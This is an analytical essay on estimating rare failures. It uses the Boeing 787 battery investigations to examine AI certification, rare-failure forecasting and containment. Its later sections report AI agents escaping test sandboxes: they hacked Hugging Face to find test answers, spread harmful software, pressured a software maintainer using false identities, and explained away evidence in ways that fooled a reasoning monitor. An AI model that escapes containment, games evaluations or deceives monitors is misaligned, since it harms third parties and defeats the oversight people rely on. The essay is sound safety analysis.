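No 787 cell had been in service when GS Yuasa did its analysis, so the company used data from large industrial cells with a similar structure. Dividing zero failures by their total operating time would have given an implausible failure rate of zero. GS Yuasa instead used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing any number of rare, independent events at a given average rate. An analyst can use it to work out how high the true rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing no failures.

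The estimated failure rate depends on the confidence level, which sets how much to allow for chance. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, GS Yuasa used 60%, so its estimate was the rate at which it would have had a 60% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians more often use 95% or 99%. The board thought the 60% might have come from a Japanese industrial standard, but that standard covers electronic parts produced continuously to essentially the same design, and it also offers a 90% level.

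When no failures have been observed, the failure rate estimated at 95% confidence is about 3.3 times the rate estimated at 60% confidence. This mattered because Boeing's prediction for venting without fire was already at the limit of 1 in 10 million. At 95% confidence, the same data would have given a rate of about 1 in 3 million, which is above the limit.

The NTSB nevertheless considered the method consistent with industry practice for parts that are made by a controlled process and face similar stresses in use. A better confidence level would also have closed very little of the gap between predicted and observed failure rates that appeared in 2013.

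### Two ventings in 52,000 flight hours

By January 16, 2013, the world's 787 fleet had flown just under 52,000 hours, and battery cells had vented on two aircraft. If the rate were 1 venting in 10 million hours, the expected number of ventings over that time would have been 0.0052. When the expected number is this small, the chance of two or more events is roughly half its square, or about 1 in 74,000.

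The prediction may have applied to each battery separately. Every 787 carries two, so counting them separately doubles the hours of exposure, but this makes the claim only slightly easier to reconcile with what happened.

| | If the claim is per aircraft | If the claim is per battery |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of exposure | 52,000 | 104,000 |
| Expected events | 0.0052 | 0.0104 |
| Chance of two or more events | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
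| Observed rate compared with the claim | 385 times | 190 times |
| 95% interval for that ratio | 47 to 1,390 times | 23 to 690 times |

The intervals are wide because two events are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 events in the same number of hours. Even the lowest figure in the table is 23 times the claimed rate, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the two events.

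Stopping the count just after a failure makes the observed rate look worse than it would at a randomly chosen time, so a longer period is fairer. In January 2014, when the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, a cell vented on a third aircraft, at Narita. Three events in that time give a rate 120 times the one claimed per aircraft, with an interval of about 25 to 350 times, although by then the airlines were flying with modified batteries. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to review the estimated failure rate and, if necessary, the safety assessment that used it.

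Counting only flight hours also leaves out the time when a battery sits in a parked aircraft. The Japan Airlines 787 had been in flight for 169 of the roughly 432 hours since its delivery. If that proportion was typical, counting every hour would raise the expected number of events to about 0.013, and the chance of two or more would still be only about 1 in 11,000.

### What a clean record can prove

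A simple rule shows how much GS Yuasa could have learned from its industrial cells. Suppose each trial has a small probability p of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If it were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one.

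For the battery, the trials are hours of operation. If an eight-cell battery vents once in 10 million hours, each cell vents once in 80 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate at 95% confidence requires 240 million cell-hours without a failure. With 14,000 cells, each would have to run for about 17,000 hours, or two years of continuous operation. If the claim covered both of an aircraft's batteries, each cell would need about four years. At the 60% confidence level that GS Yuasa used, seven months would be enough for the per-battery claim. These figures ignore GS Yuasa's correction for cell size.

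GS Yuasa used the cells' total operating time in its calculation, but neither the NTSB nor the Japan Transport Safety Board reports the figure, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Still, two years of industrial service is not an implausible amount, so the claim may well have been justified for the industrial cells.

GS Yuasa may have undercounted failures because it relied on customers to report them. The upper bound would double if customers reported only half of all failures, and would be ten times as high if they reported one in ten. Either error would be serious, but much smaller than the gap between the predicted failure rate and the rate seen in the fleet.

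### Applying the industrial rate to an aircraft

GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its materials. The industrial cells had a somewhat different chemistry, which the company thought could change the effects of a failure but not its probability. It also expected both kinds of cell to face similar conditions in use.

The NTSB found no documented analysis to support that last judgment. Nobody had compared the environments or duty cycles (the patterns of charging and discharging) of aircraft and industrial batteries. Aircraft batteries go through repeated changes of altitude, unlike industrial ones. Extra mechanical or electrical stress could make known failures happen sooner, or cause failures that had never appeared in industrial service.

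Temperature may have been another difference. All three ventings happened in January, and the Japan Transport Safety Board thought that cold could have contributed by making lithium metal more likely to build up inside the cells during charging, though it acknowledged that three events were too few to be sure. More years of industrial data could have settled the question only if those cells had also been charged after cold nights.

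The 2006 fire and the 2009 venting were also evidence about 787 batteries, and both happened before Boeing completed its safety assessment. The companies had changed the design after each event, so they had a reason to exclude both from a failure rate for normal service. But the events should have made a reviewer hesitate to accept that the best estimate for 787 cells came from different cells that had never failed.

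The NTSB thought the three companies should have analyzed the differences between the two uses and tested how those differences affected the battery. Engineers commonly do this with accelerated stress tests, which expose parts to harsher conditions than normal so that weaknesses appear sooner. Such tests might not have produced a precise rate, but they could have shown whether the industrial rate was usable.

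### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, then:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that." A safety assessment gives only the first term on the right, P(X | A). To get the actual probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the failure would be if it is.

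In Ord and colleagues' example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds 1 in a million to the probability, which makes the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

The same calculation works for the battery. Suppose a reviewer in 2009 was 99% sure that the industrial cells were a good guide to the 787, and that if they were a poor guide, cells would vent at the rate later seen in the fleet. The first possibility contributes 0.99 ventings per 10 million flight hours and the second contributes 3.85, so the total is nearly five times Boeing's prediction. The total would stay within twice the prediction only if the reviewer were at least 99.7% sure.

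Nobody knew the fleet's rate in 2009, so a reviewer would have had to choose a pessimistic figure and see how much it changed the result. This is still worth doing because it shows where more evidence would help. Here, doubling the number of industrial cells would have barely changed the total, while a good comparison of the two environments could have reduced it greatly.

It is harder to say how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, and one sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. These are not error rates for aircraft safety assessments, but they make 99.7% confidence in an undocumented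 assumption look hard to justify.

Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For the battery, the theory was that failures occur independently at a steady average rate. The model was that industrial cells were representative of cells on an aircraft. The calculations turned operating time into a failure rate and corrected it for cell size. Rechecking the arithmetic would have reduced only the doubt about the calculations, and most of the risk of error was in the model.

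Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but a probability of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also argue that an estimate can be good enough even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt: both would have to be wrong. For the 787, a stress test of the actual cells would have been closer to an independent argument than more data from industry would.

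*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper argues that the upper limit on the total risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, which might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. This limit would be a very poor estimate of the risk itself, because an assessment can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion. The formula therefore includes the probability of the failure when the assessment is flawed.

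New evidence should also change how much a reviewer trusts the argument. Two events in 52,000 hours were far more likely if the assumption was wrong, so a reviewer who had been 99% sure of it should have become about 99.8% sure that it was false. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses an alternative failure rate chosen to fit the two events. With an alternative rate ten times lower, the reviewer should still have become about 93% sure that the assumption was false.

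### Rates too low to test

The limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* both concluded that testing safety-critical software could not establish failure rates this low in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record proves little to someone who starts with no view about the failure rate. After a system has run for some period without failing, that person should give it only about an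 even chance of surviving another period of the same length.

Aviation engineers usually support a claim that a failure is very rare by multiplying the rates of more common failures. If a dangerous outcome requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test for a rate of 1 in 100,000. But the multiplication works only if the failures are independent, and proving that can be as hard as testing for the combined rate directly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume two versions of a component will fail independently, even when separate teams build them.

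Bloomfield and Rushby also want a safety argument to separate how safe the system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A claim might be that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, with 95% confidence. They interpret the 95% as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. Boeing's prediction gave a failure rate but no confidence level, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a measurement.

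### Estimating rare failures in language models

A popular AI model answers billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to show up in millions of tests could still happen many times a day. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen from much smaller samples.

In an early attempt, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) in response to artificial prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to kinds of behavior, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A model may refuse such a request almost every time but comply once in several thousand attempts. The researchers estimated the probability of compliance for each request in a small test set, then used the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a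 much larger set.

The prediction relies on the highest risk rising in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer 1 time in 22,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1 time in 3,000. Under the pattern Jones and colleagues found, the riskiest of 100,000 would get one about 1 time in 170. They take the logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign, take the logarithm again, and fit a straight line through the results for the ten highest-risk requests.

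The forecasting method was tested on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An approver should care most about underestimates, because they make a model look safer than it is.

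Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast, but an error that large could mean ten deletions a day when the forecast was one. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets, and they assumed that test requests and real requests came from the same source. They point out that people may change their requests as they learn how a model behaves. GS Yuasa had the same difficulty, because its formula could extrapolate from the industrial record to more hours of industrial use, but not to a different kind of use.

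In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. In one experiment, they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

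To estimate the rate of harmful answers from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of that size. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

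The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents an agent from a developer normally lacks. It also works best if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. For example, someone who made a coding agent more willing to obey malicious commands would learn little about how often the original misreads folder names.

A third method needs only the model's answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 in 10 prompts leads to a long answer, 1 in 10 of those leads to a very long one, and 1 in 10 of those leads to an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the program searches near the prompts that gave the worst results so far. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated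 how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers.

For the coding agent, the stages might be opening a folder outside the task, preparing a command that would change it, and running that command. But an agent that misread a folder's name might go straight to deleting it, with no warning signs for the program to follow. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts from a mathematical distribution, and their estimated probabilities varied considerably with the distribution they chose. They warn that their figures do not show how often a behavior will occur in real use.

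Developers can instead test with prompts that resemble real ones. OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, but Eshra and colleagues note that the simulation becomes less informative as events become rarer. So far, the methods that handle rare events best use the least realistic prompts or need the strongest assumptions about how risk grows.

### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for AI systems that would work somewhat like aviation's numerical limits. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and define the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would use statistical sampling to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was below the acceptable rate. The developer would have to repeat the test after a significant update.

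Setting the limit first is better than judging the results afterward, and it makes disagreements about acceptable risk public. The sampling is harder to defend at very low failure rates. The method makes many small changes to an input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), an analyst can calculate how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if the test produced none.

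That calculation depends heavily on the far end of the curve, where the analyst has no data. Suppose a mistake requires a score six standard deviations above the average. The normal distribution puts the probability at about 1 in a billion. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the analyst thinks, the threshold is five standard deviations away and the probability is about 290 times as high.

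Levy and Perl recommend a statistical test to check whether the scores are normal, and they acknowledge that some language-model data fail it. In one such case, the method's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. This is accurate enough for a system that fails 5% of the time, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit of 1 in a billion in their example of an automatic braking system for cars.

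They also use Hoeffding's inequality to set a margin of error when they average results over many inputs, and count it as an advantage that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. They don't give that size for the braking system. At 99% confidence, a margin of 1 in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take a computer checking a million inputs a second more than 70,000 years.

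The certificate would be more practical for limits such as 1 in 100. Even then, it would not cover inputs outside the chosen range or deliberate attacks. For the coding agent, it would therefore not cover malicious commands hidden in files, one of the three root causes the company suspects.

### When a developer calls a risk "very low"

Developers often describe the remaining risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, for example, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of its models' own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe. Given how little anyone can measure about such events, this may be more honest than giving a number without evidence to support it.

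Aviation regulators also use words to describe how rare a failure is, but they define each phrase and attach a numerical limit to it. In the European guidance that the Japan Transport Safety Board reproduces, an "extremely remote" failure is not expected to happen to any particular aircraft in its lifetime, although it may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type. An "extremely improbable" failure is not expected to happen to any aircraft of the type. The 787 shows that a claim made in defined terms can still be wrong, but because Boeing had committed itself to a number, the error was clear within 52,000 hours.

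Without a definition of "very low", the company with the coding agent could not do that. If it means 1 in 10,000 tasks, the agent will destroy data about 100 times a day. If it means 1 in 1 billion, the company can expect one incident in nearly three years. The developer and the company could agree that the risk is very low while expecting very different results.

When a developer says a failure is very rare, the company should ask what event the developer means, over how many tasks or how much time, and with which safeguards in place. It should also ask what observations would lead the developer to withdraw the claim. If the developer has no figure, it can still say whether its judgment comes from test results, experience with earlier models or the opinions of its staff, so that the company can decide how much weight to give it.

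### How many clean tasks the coding agent needs

Suppose the developer reports that the agent completed 20,000 test tasks without accessing data outside the assigned task. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700, or about 150 failures a day at 1 million tasks a day.

| Clean test tasks | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures a day at 1 million tasks |
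|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 in 530 | 1,900 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 10 days |

These are upper limits, and the agent could be much safer. But the company has no evidence from the tests that it is.

Running 30 million tasks would take a month at the agent's planned working speed, or less if the company ran more copies. This is expensive but possible. Writing 30 million realistic tasks is harder. The testers could write 3,000 tasks and run each one 10,000 times, but if the agent's failures depend mainly on the type of task, the sample is closer to 3,000 than to 30 million. The agent could then fail every time on up to 1 in 1,000 types of task, and such tasks would come up 1,000 times a day.

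The difficult conditions in the company's test plan need separate treatment because they are more common in the tests than in real work. Levy and Perl suggest multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs, then adding up the results. Suppose one combination of conditions occurs in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, and the agent passes all 100 tests of it. The failure rate in that combination could still be 3%, which would cause 30 failures a day if the agent did 1,000 such tasks daily. The company should therefore run more tests on the combinations that are common in its maintenance logs.

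A monitor that blocks harmful commands could reduce the number of tests needed. If the agent attempts a harmful deletion in at most 1 task in 10,000, and the monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 1,000, data would be lost in at most 1 task in 10 million. Testing these two claims takes about 30,000 tasks in which the agent attempts no harmful deletion and 3,000 attempts that the monitor blocks. But the agent and the monitor might make the same mistake. For example, a folder of customer records whose name suggests temporary files could mislead both. If the monitor missed half of the agent's real attempts for reasons like this, the company would lose data 50 times a day. The 3,000 attempts should therefore, as far as possible, be mistakes that the agent actually made under difficult conditions, not just obvious attacks.

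Even after 30 million tasks without a failure, the tests may not have resembled real use. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that they did not, in which case the agent would fail once in 10,000 tasks. The expected average is then about 1.1 failures a day, or 11 times the rate the tests appeared to establish. But the company would probably see either one failure every ten days or 100 a day, and it would discover which within hours.

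The company can use this to set a rule before the agent starts work. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is about 10%, so a single failure would not be very surprising. The chance of two or more is about 1 in 200, so after a second failure in one day the company should stop relying on the developer's figure and revoke the agent's permission to delete. The company should also start with far fewer than 1 million tasks a day. At 10,000 a day, an agent that failed once in 10,000 tasks would cause about one failure on the first day instead of 100, and the company would still have a good chance of noticing the problem within a few days.

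## Accepting containment when the cause is unknown

If testing cannot show that a failure is rare enough, an approver can assume that it will happen and ask what will limit the harm. The FAA did this in April 2013, when it approved a modified 787 battery before anyone knew what had started either of the January failures. Boeing had tried to make failures less likely, but it also put each battery in a steel enclosure meant to protect the aircraft when one failed.

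### The modified battery

The FAA approved Boeing's certification plan for the new design in March 2013, and FAA specialists watched the tests. The order requiring the modification grouped the changes into three levels, which the NTSB report reproduces.

At the first level, Boeing tried to prevent a cell from failing. It insulated each cell electrically and secured the terminals with locking nuts, because a loose connection can overheat. It improved drainage so condensation would not collect in the battery case, and changed the monitoring and charging equipment to keep the cells within a narrower voltage range. It also required changes in how the batteries were made and tested at the factory.

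The second level was meant to keep a failure in one cell from spreading to others. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and between the cells and the case, and covered the internal wiring with heat-resistant sleeves. New vents in the case let hot gas out so it would not heat the intact cells.

The third level was containment. The battery case now sits inside a sealed stainless steel enclosure, connected to the outside of the aircraft by a titanium duct that a thin metal disc keeps closed. If a failing battery raises the pressure in the enclosure, the disc bursts and the gas escapes outside the aircraft. The disc needs no electricity, unlike the valves that should have cleared the smoke in Boston.

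The enclosure also changed what firefighters do. In Boston they worked in thick smoke next to the battery, and a captain burned his neck when it "exploded," as he put it. Under Boeing's new procedures, firefighters stay out of the bay while the battery vents overboard, then check for flames.

### What investigators never found

The NTSB could not determine what caused the internal short circuit in Boston because heat destroyed too much evidence, and later laboratory tests did not settle the question. In its comments on the report, the BEA called the short circuit a "way point" and not a root cause. That is fair, because something must have created the path between the electrodes.

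The battery failure had many possible causes. The NTSB found that workers at GS Yuasa's factory flattened round electrode rolls into ovals by hand, which can wrinkle the foil. Welders worked in the same area as people assembling the insides of cells, and the welding released metal particles into the air. GS Yuasa X-rayed finished cells, but at a resolution too low to show the individual layers of a roll. The company did not know that its scans could miss small particles.

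Contractors also took apart cells from the Boston aircraft's other battery, which had not failed. They found numerous wrinkles, some with silvery deposits next to them that looked like lithium metal. Such deposits can lead to a short circuit. The NTSB concluded from all this evidence that the manufacturing process allowed defects that could cause an internal short circuit, but not that one of them had caused the fire.

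Several of Boeing's changes therefore addressed possible causes, such as condensation. Tests showed that moisture could create an electrical path between a cell and the battery case and could make a cell fail. But the Boston cells did not have the kind of damage seen in the moisture test. Better drainage removed this risk, but probably would not have prevented the Boston failure.

The changes at the factory may have mattered more, but when the NTSB visited, workers were on 12-hour shifts to meet demand for the modified batteries. The NTSB pointed out that people who inspect parts by eye miss more defects as a shift goes on, especially when defects seem rare.

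### The failure at Narita

On January 14, 2014, a modified main battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 being prepared for departure at Narita. Maintenance workers saw smoke outside the cockpit window, which was expected because the system vents overboard. According to preliminary information in the NTSB report, one cell had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the electrolyte.

The Narita incident showed that the first level of protection could not prevent every failure and that the third could handle at least a small one. It provided less evidence about the second level, because the runaway apparently stayed in one cell but had also done so in three of the six documented nail tests on the old battery. Since only one cell vented, the incident did not test the enclosure against its worst case of all eight cells venting.

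It is also hard to tell whether the changes made battery failures less frequent, because there were only three. Two occurred in the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours and one, at Narita, in roughly the next 200,000, so the failure rate appeared to fall by a factor of nearly eight. But if the changes had made no difference and the three failures were spread randomly over the 250,000 hours, the chance of at least two falling in the first 52,000 would be about 11%, which is too high to rule out luck.

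### Arguments for and against containment

The enclosure is useful because it works the same way whether a short circuit comes from a wrinkle, a metal particle, charging in the cold or something nobody has thought of. ARP 4754 allows this kind of response to a doubtful assumption. Waiting for the root cause could also have kept the fleet on the ground indefinitely, since the NTSB investigated for 22 months and did not find it.

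One objection is that failures continue, and each one tests the barrier again. Suppose batteries kept failing at the rate seen before the grounding, once in 26,000 flight hours, and an uncontained failure counted as catastrophic. The enclosure could then fail to hold in only about 1 of every 38,000 battery failures without the aircraft exceeding the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At the lower rate after the modification, it could fail in 1 of every 5,000. By the rule of three, showing even this by testing alone would take 15,000 burned batteries without a breach. Engineers have to rely on safety margins instead, for example by making the enclosure strong enough to withstand much more than the worst failure they can produce.

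The worst failure that the containment is designed for is itself an assumption. In one Japanese nail test, all eight cells vented within 46 minutes. If they vented within one minute, the duct would have to carry gas about 46 times as fast on average. The BEA's point matters here because engineers who don't know what starts a failure cannot be sure that the same cause would never start a faster one.

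A battery whose failure is contained still stops working. The aircraft normally has other sources of power, but without knowing the root cause, nobody could say how likely both batteries were to fail on the same flight.

People may also lose interest in the cause once the aircraft are flying again. The FAA wrote that its order was meant to return them to service "as soon as possible," and a company with a working fleet has less reason to pay for a long investigation.

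On balance, the FAA's decision was reasonable. A battery of eight cells holds a limited amount of energy, so engineers could estimate the worst case and design for it. If they had been unable to bound the possible harm, not knowing the cause would have been a good reason to keep the aircraft grounded.

### Measuring the wrong place

Containment works best when people know early that something has gone wrong. The original battery's monitoring boards could miss an overheating cell because their temperature sensors were on two of the bus bars, the metal bars that link the cells. Heat takes time to travel from inside a cell to a bar, and some of it escapes on the way, so the sensor readings lagged behind the hot cell's temperature and were lower.

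Even a correct reading could only have stopped the charger. The boards could open the contactor, which disconnects the battery, only if they detected too high a voltage. The designers had reserved disconnection, the strongest response, for overcharging, the danger they understood best.

The flight recorder shows how misleading the signals were in Boston. The battery's voltage began to fall at 10:21:01. Three seconds later, about 45 amps flowed into the battery for some four seconds, apparently because the charger was trying to recharge it. The battery failure message appeared at 10:21:15 and disappeared 26 seconds later, just after the aircraft lost power. Anyone who looked only at that message would have thought the problem was over, but firefighters did not have the situation under control for almost two hours.

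The recorder also kept storing the last value it had received when some sources stopped sending data, so a failed sensor could appear to be giving a steady reading. The monitoring boards had no permanent memory, and the recorder did not store their data, so investigators had no history of each cell's temperature and voltage. The NTSB wanted future batteries to monitor and record both for every cell.

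### Protections against a capability nobody could rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under its safety framework, the stricter standard, ASL-3, applies when a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities or when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted to develop and test the protections before they became necessary.

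Anthropic could not confirm that the model lacked the capability, so it prepared for the possibility that the model had it, much like building an enclosure for a battery that might never burn.

Some of the protections are filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, tricks that get around a model's safeguards across many different requests. Anthropic did not try to stop every narrower jailbreak or block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and respond quickly.

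More than 100 other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole them could run the model without any filters. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If, hypothetically, the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, copying them would take about six weeks, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary. Of all the ASL-3 protections, this one is the most like the steel enclosure, because it slows a thief no matter how the thief got in.

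The protections also depend on an assumed worst case. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, so a national intelligence agency might defeat them.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. That is sensible as long as it bases that conclusion on evidence of what the model can do. A lack of incidents while the filters are running would be poor evidence, just as years of flying without a cabin fire would not show that the 787 did not need its enclosure.

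The policy behind the protections can change too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The current policy puts more weight on published risk reports and outside review. A customer who relies on a developer's promise should therefore check periodically that it still holds.

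### Test environments that did not contain the agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These tests are meant to measure the most a model can do, so testers switch off many of the safeguards that protect the public. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the test environment.

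OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on July 21. It had believed its test environment was highly isolated, with only a restricted way to install software. The models exploited previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it on its own systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. By July 8, agents were back on the internet. The people handling the outage did not know how significant the May sighting was. As with the repairs to the 787 battery after 2006 and 2009,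 they fixed one fault without learning that the containment as a whole was in doubt.

OpenAI already used software that monitors models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests in which its more capable models use tools, and it is separating its networks so that a single breach does not give access to the internet. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

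OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in three incidents, Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. In one case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the activity.

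In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense," which was how the environment was configured. It paused some tests, strengthened the isolation of others and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check the isolation before each test. They must also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

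AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

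AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected it on July 28. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own the day AISI published its findings.

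### Why the agents did it

Anthropic first attributed the models' attacks on real systems to a belief that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted what the models wrote about their beliefs too much. On closer study, it found recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but like the short circuit in the battery, it is an intermediate step rather than the root cause.

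The tendency remains in newer models. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' outputs described the situation, this time correctly, as a simulation. Still, at a rate anywhere near 30%, safety would depend heavily on the barriers.

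Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the case involving Mythos 5 because the model had written that nothing around it was real, and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is only a proxy for the danger, as the temperature of a bus bar is.

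### When to accept a barrier

An approver who is asked to accept containment without a known root cause should be able to confirm seven things:

1. The worst possible harm has a limit, and someone has calculated it for several failures at once.
2. Testers have caused a real failure behind the barrier as it is installed, and someone regularly checks that the barrier is still in place.
3. The barrier does not rely on the system it contains for power, permissions or cooperation.
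4. Monitoring measures the harm itself, and people can tell a quiet monitor from a dead one.
5. The users can manage without the contained system for as long as it might be out of action.
6. Someone is still looking for the cause, using records that will survive the next failure.
7. Everyone knows in advance what will end the approval and who will make that decision.

Checking a barrier before each use takes little effort and would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents. The independence condition is harder to meet, especially since an agent, unlike heat, can look for ways around a barrier. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

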